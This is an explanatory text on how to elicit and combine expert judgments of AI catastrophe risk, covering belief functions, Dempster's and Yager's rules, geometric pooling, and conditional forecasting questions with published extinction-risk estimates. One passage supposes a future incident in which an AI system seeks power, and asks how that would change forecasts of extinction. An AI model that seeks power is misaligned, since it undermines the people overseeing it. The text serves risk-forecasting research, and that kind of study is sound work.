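Lohn would ask experts to rate the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately, and count the remainder as ignorance. Their answers can greatly affect the result when their judgments are combined. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The table shows the combined results for different interpretations of the remainder under two standard rules. Dempster's rule removes contradictions between the experts and rescales what is left, while Yager's rule counts contradictions as ignorance.

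| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The choice matters even more for the experts in the three-step example, who put the risk at 72.9% and 0.1%. Dempster's rule gives a belief in catastrophe of 72.9% if the remainders represent ignorance and 0.27% if they represent evidence against catastrophe. Anyone using the rule therefore has to ask the experts which they meant.

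Dempster's and Yager's rules both require independent evidence, which experts who have read the same papers don't have. For such experts, Lohn recommends a form of geometric pooling, partly because it is externally Bayesian. That term concerns when to update on new evidence, but the brief describes it as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. The order can still matter when experts are combined one at a time.

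Lohn's questions could also show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a group worried about AI put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have the same belief in extinction, 0.05%, if the sceptics saw strong evidence against it and the worried group saw almost no evidence either way. Interviews suggest the groups differed more broadly than this. The worried group pointed to more intelligent species having driven others extinct and was readier to trust long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics expected large changes to come slowly. But nobody asked either group to report evidence and ignorance separately.

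Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can produce strange results and that the new quantities may be no easier to estimate than probabilities. These quantities also describe only the final outcome unless experts answer separately for each step. An expert who knows a lot about how AI systems behave but little about how governments would respond should be able to record that difference in knowledge.

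### Questions that locate a disagreement

Forecasters have tried to find events that would change people's minds. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports that in a 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin and colleagues asked experts to build small trees of such events. By the researchers' measure, the resulting questions were nine times as informative as typical ones on forecasting platforms.

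In one tree, experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 17%. They gave a 54% chance that by 2050 there would be a warning incident in which an AI system sought power. Their estimate of the risk would rise to 23.4% if this happened and fall to 10.5% if it didn't.

Conditional questions can turn a dispute about the distant future into one about something people will observe sooner. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% but would raise it to 20% after a particular incident. To be consistent, the sceptic must give that incident a chance of at most 0.5%, since 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. If a worried forecaster gives it 60%, they have a specific disagreement, and the coming years will provide evidence about it. If no incident would bring their estimates closer, they probably disagree about how the world works in a way that the list of events doesn't capture.

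The answers don't show what would happen if someone intervened. A warning incident might raise the experts' estimate because it would reveal that AI systems seek power, even if the incident did little harm. A government that prevented such incidents by monitoring AI systems more closely wouldn't necessarily bring the risk down to 10.5%. If incidents prompt people to take precautions, preventing small ones could make a large one more likely.
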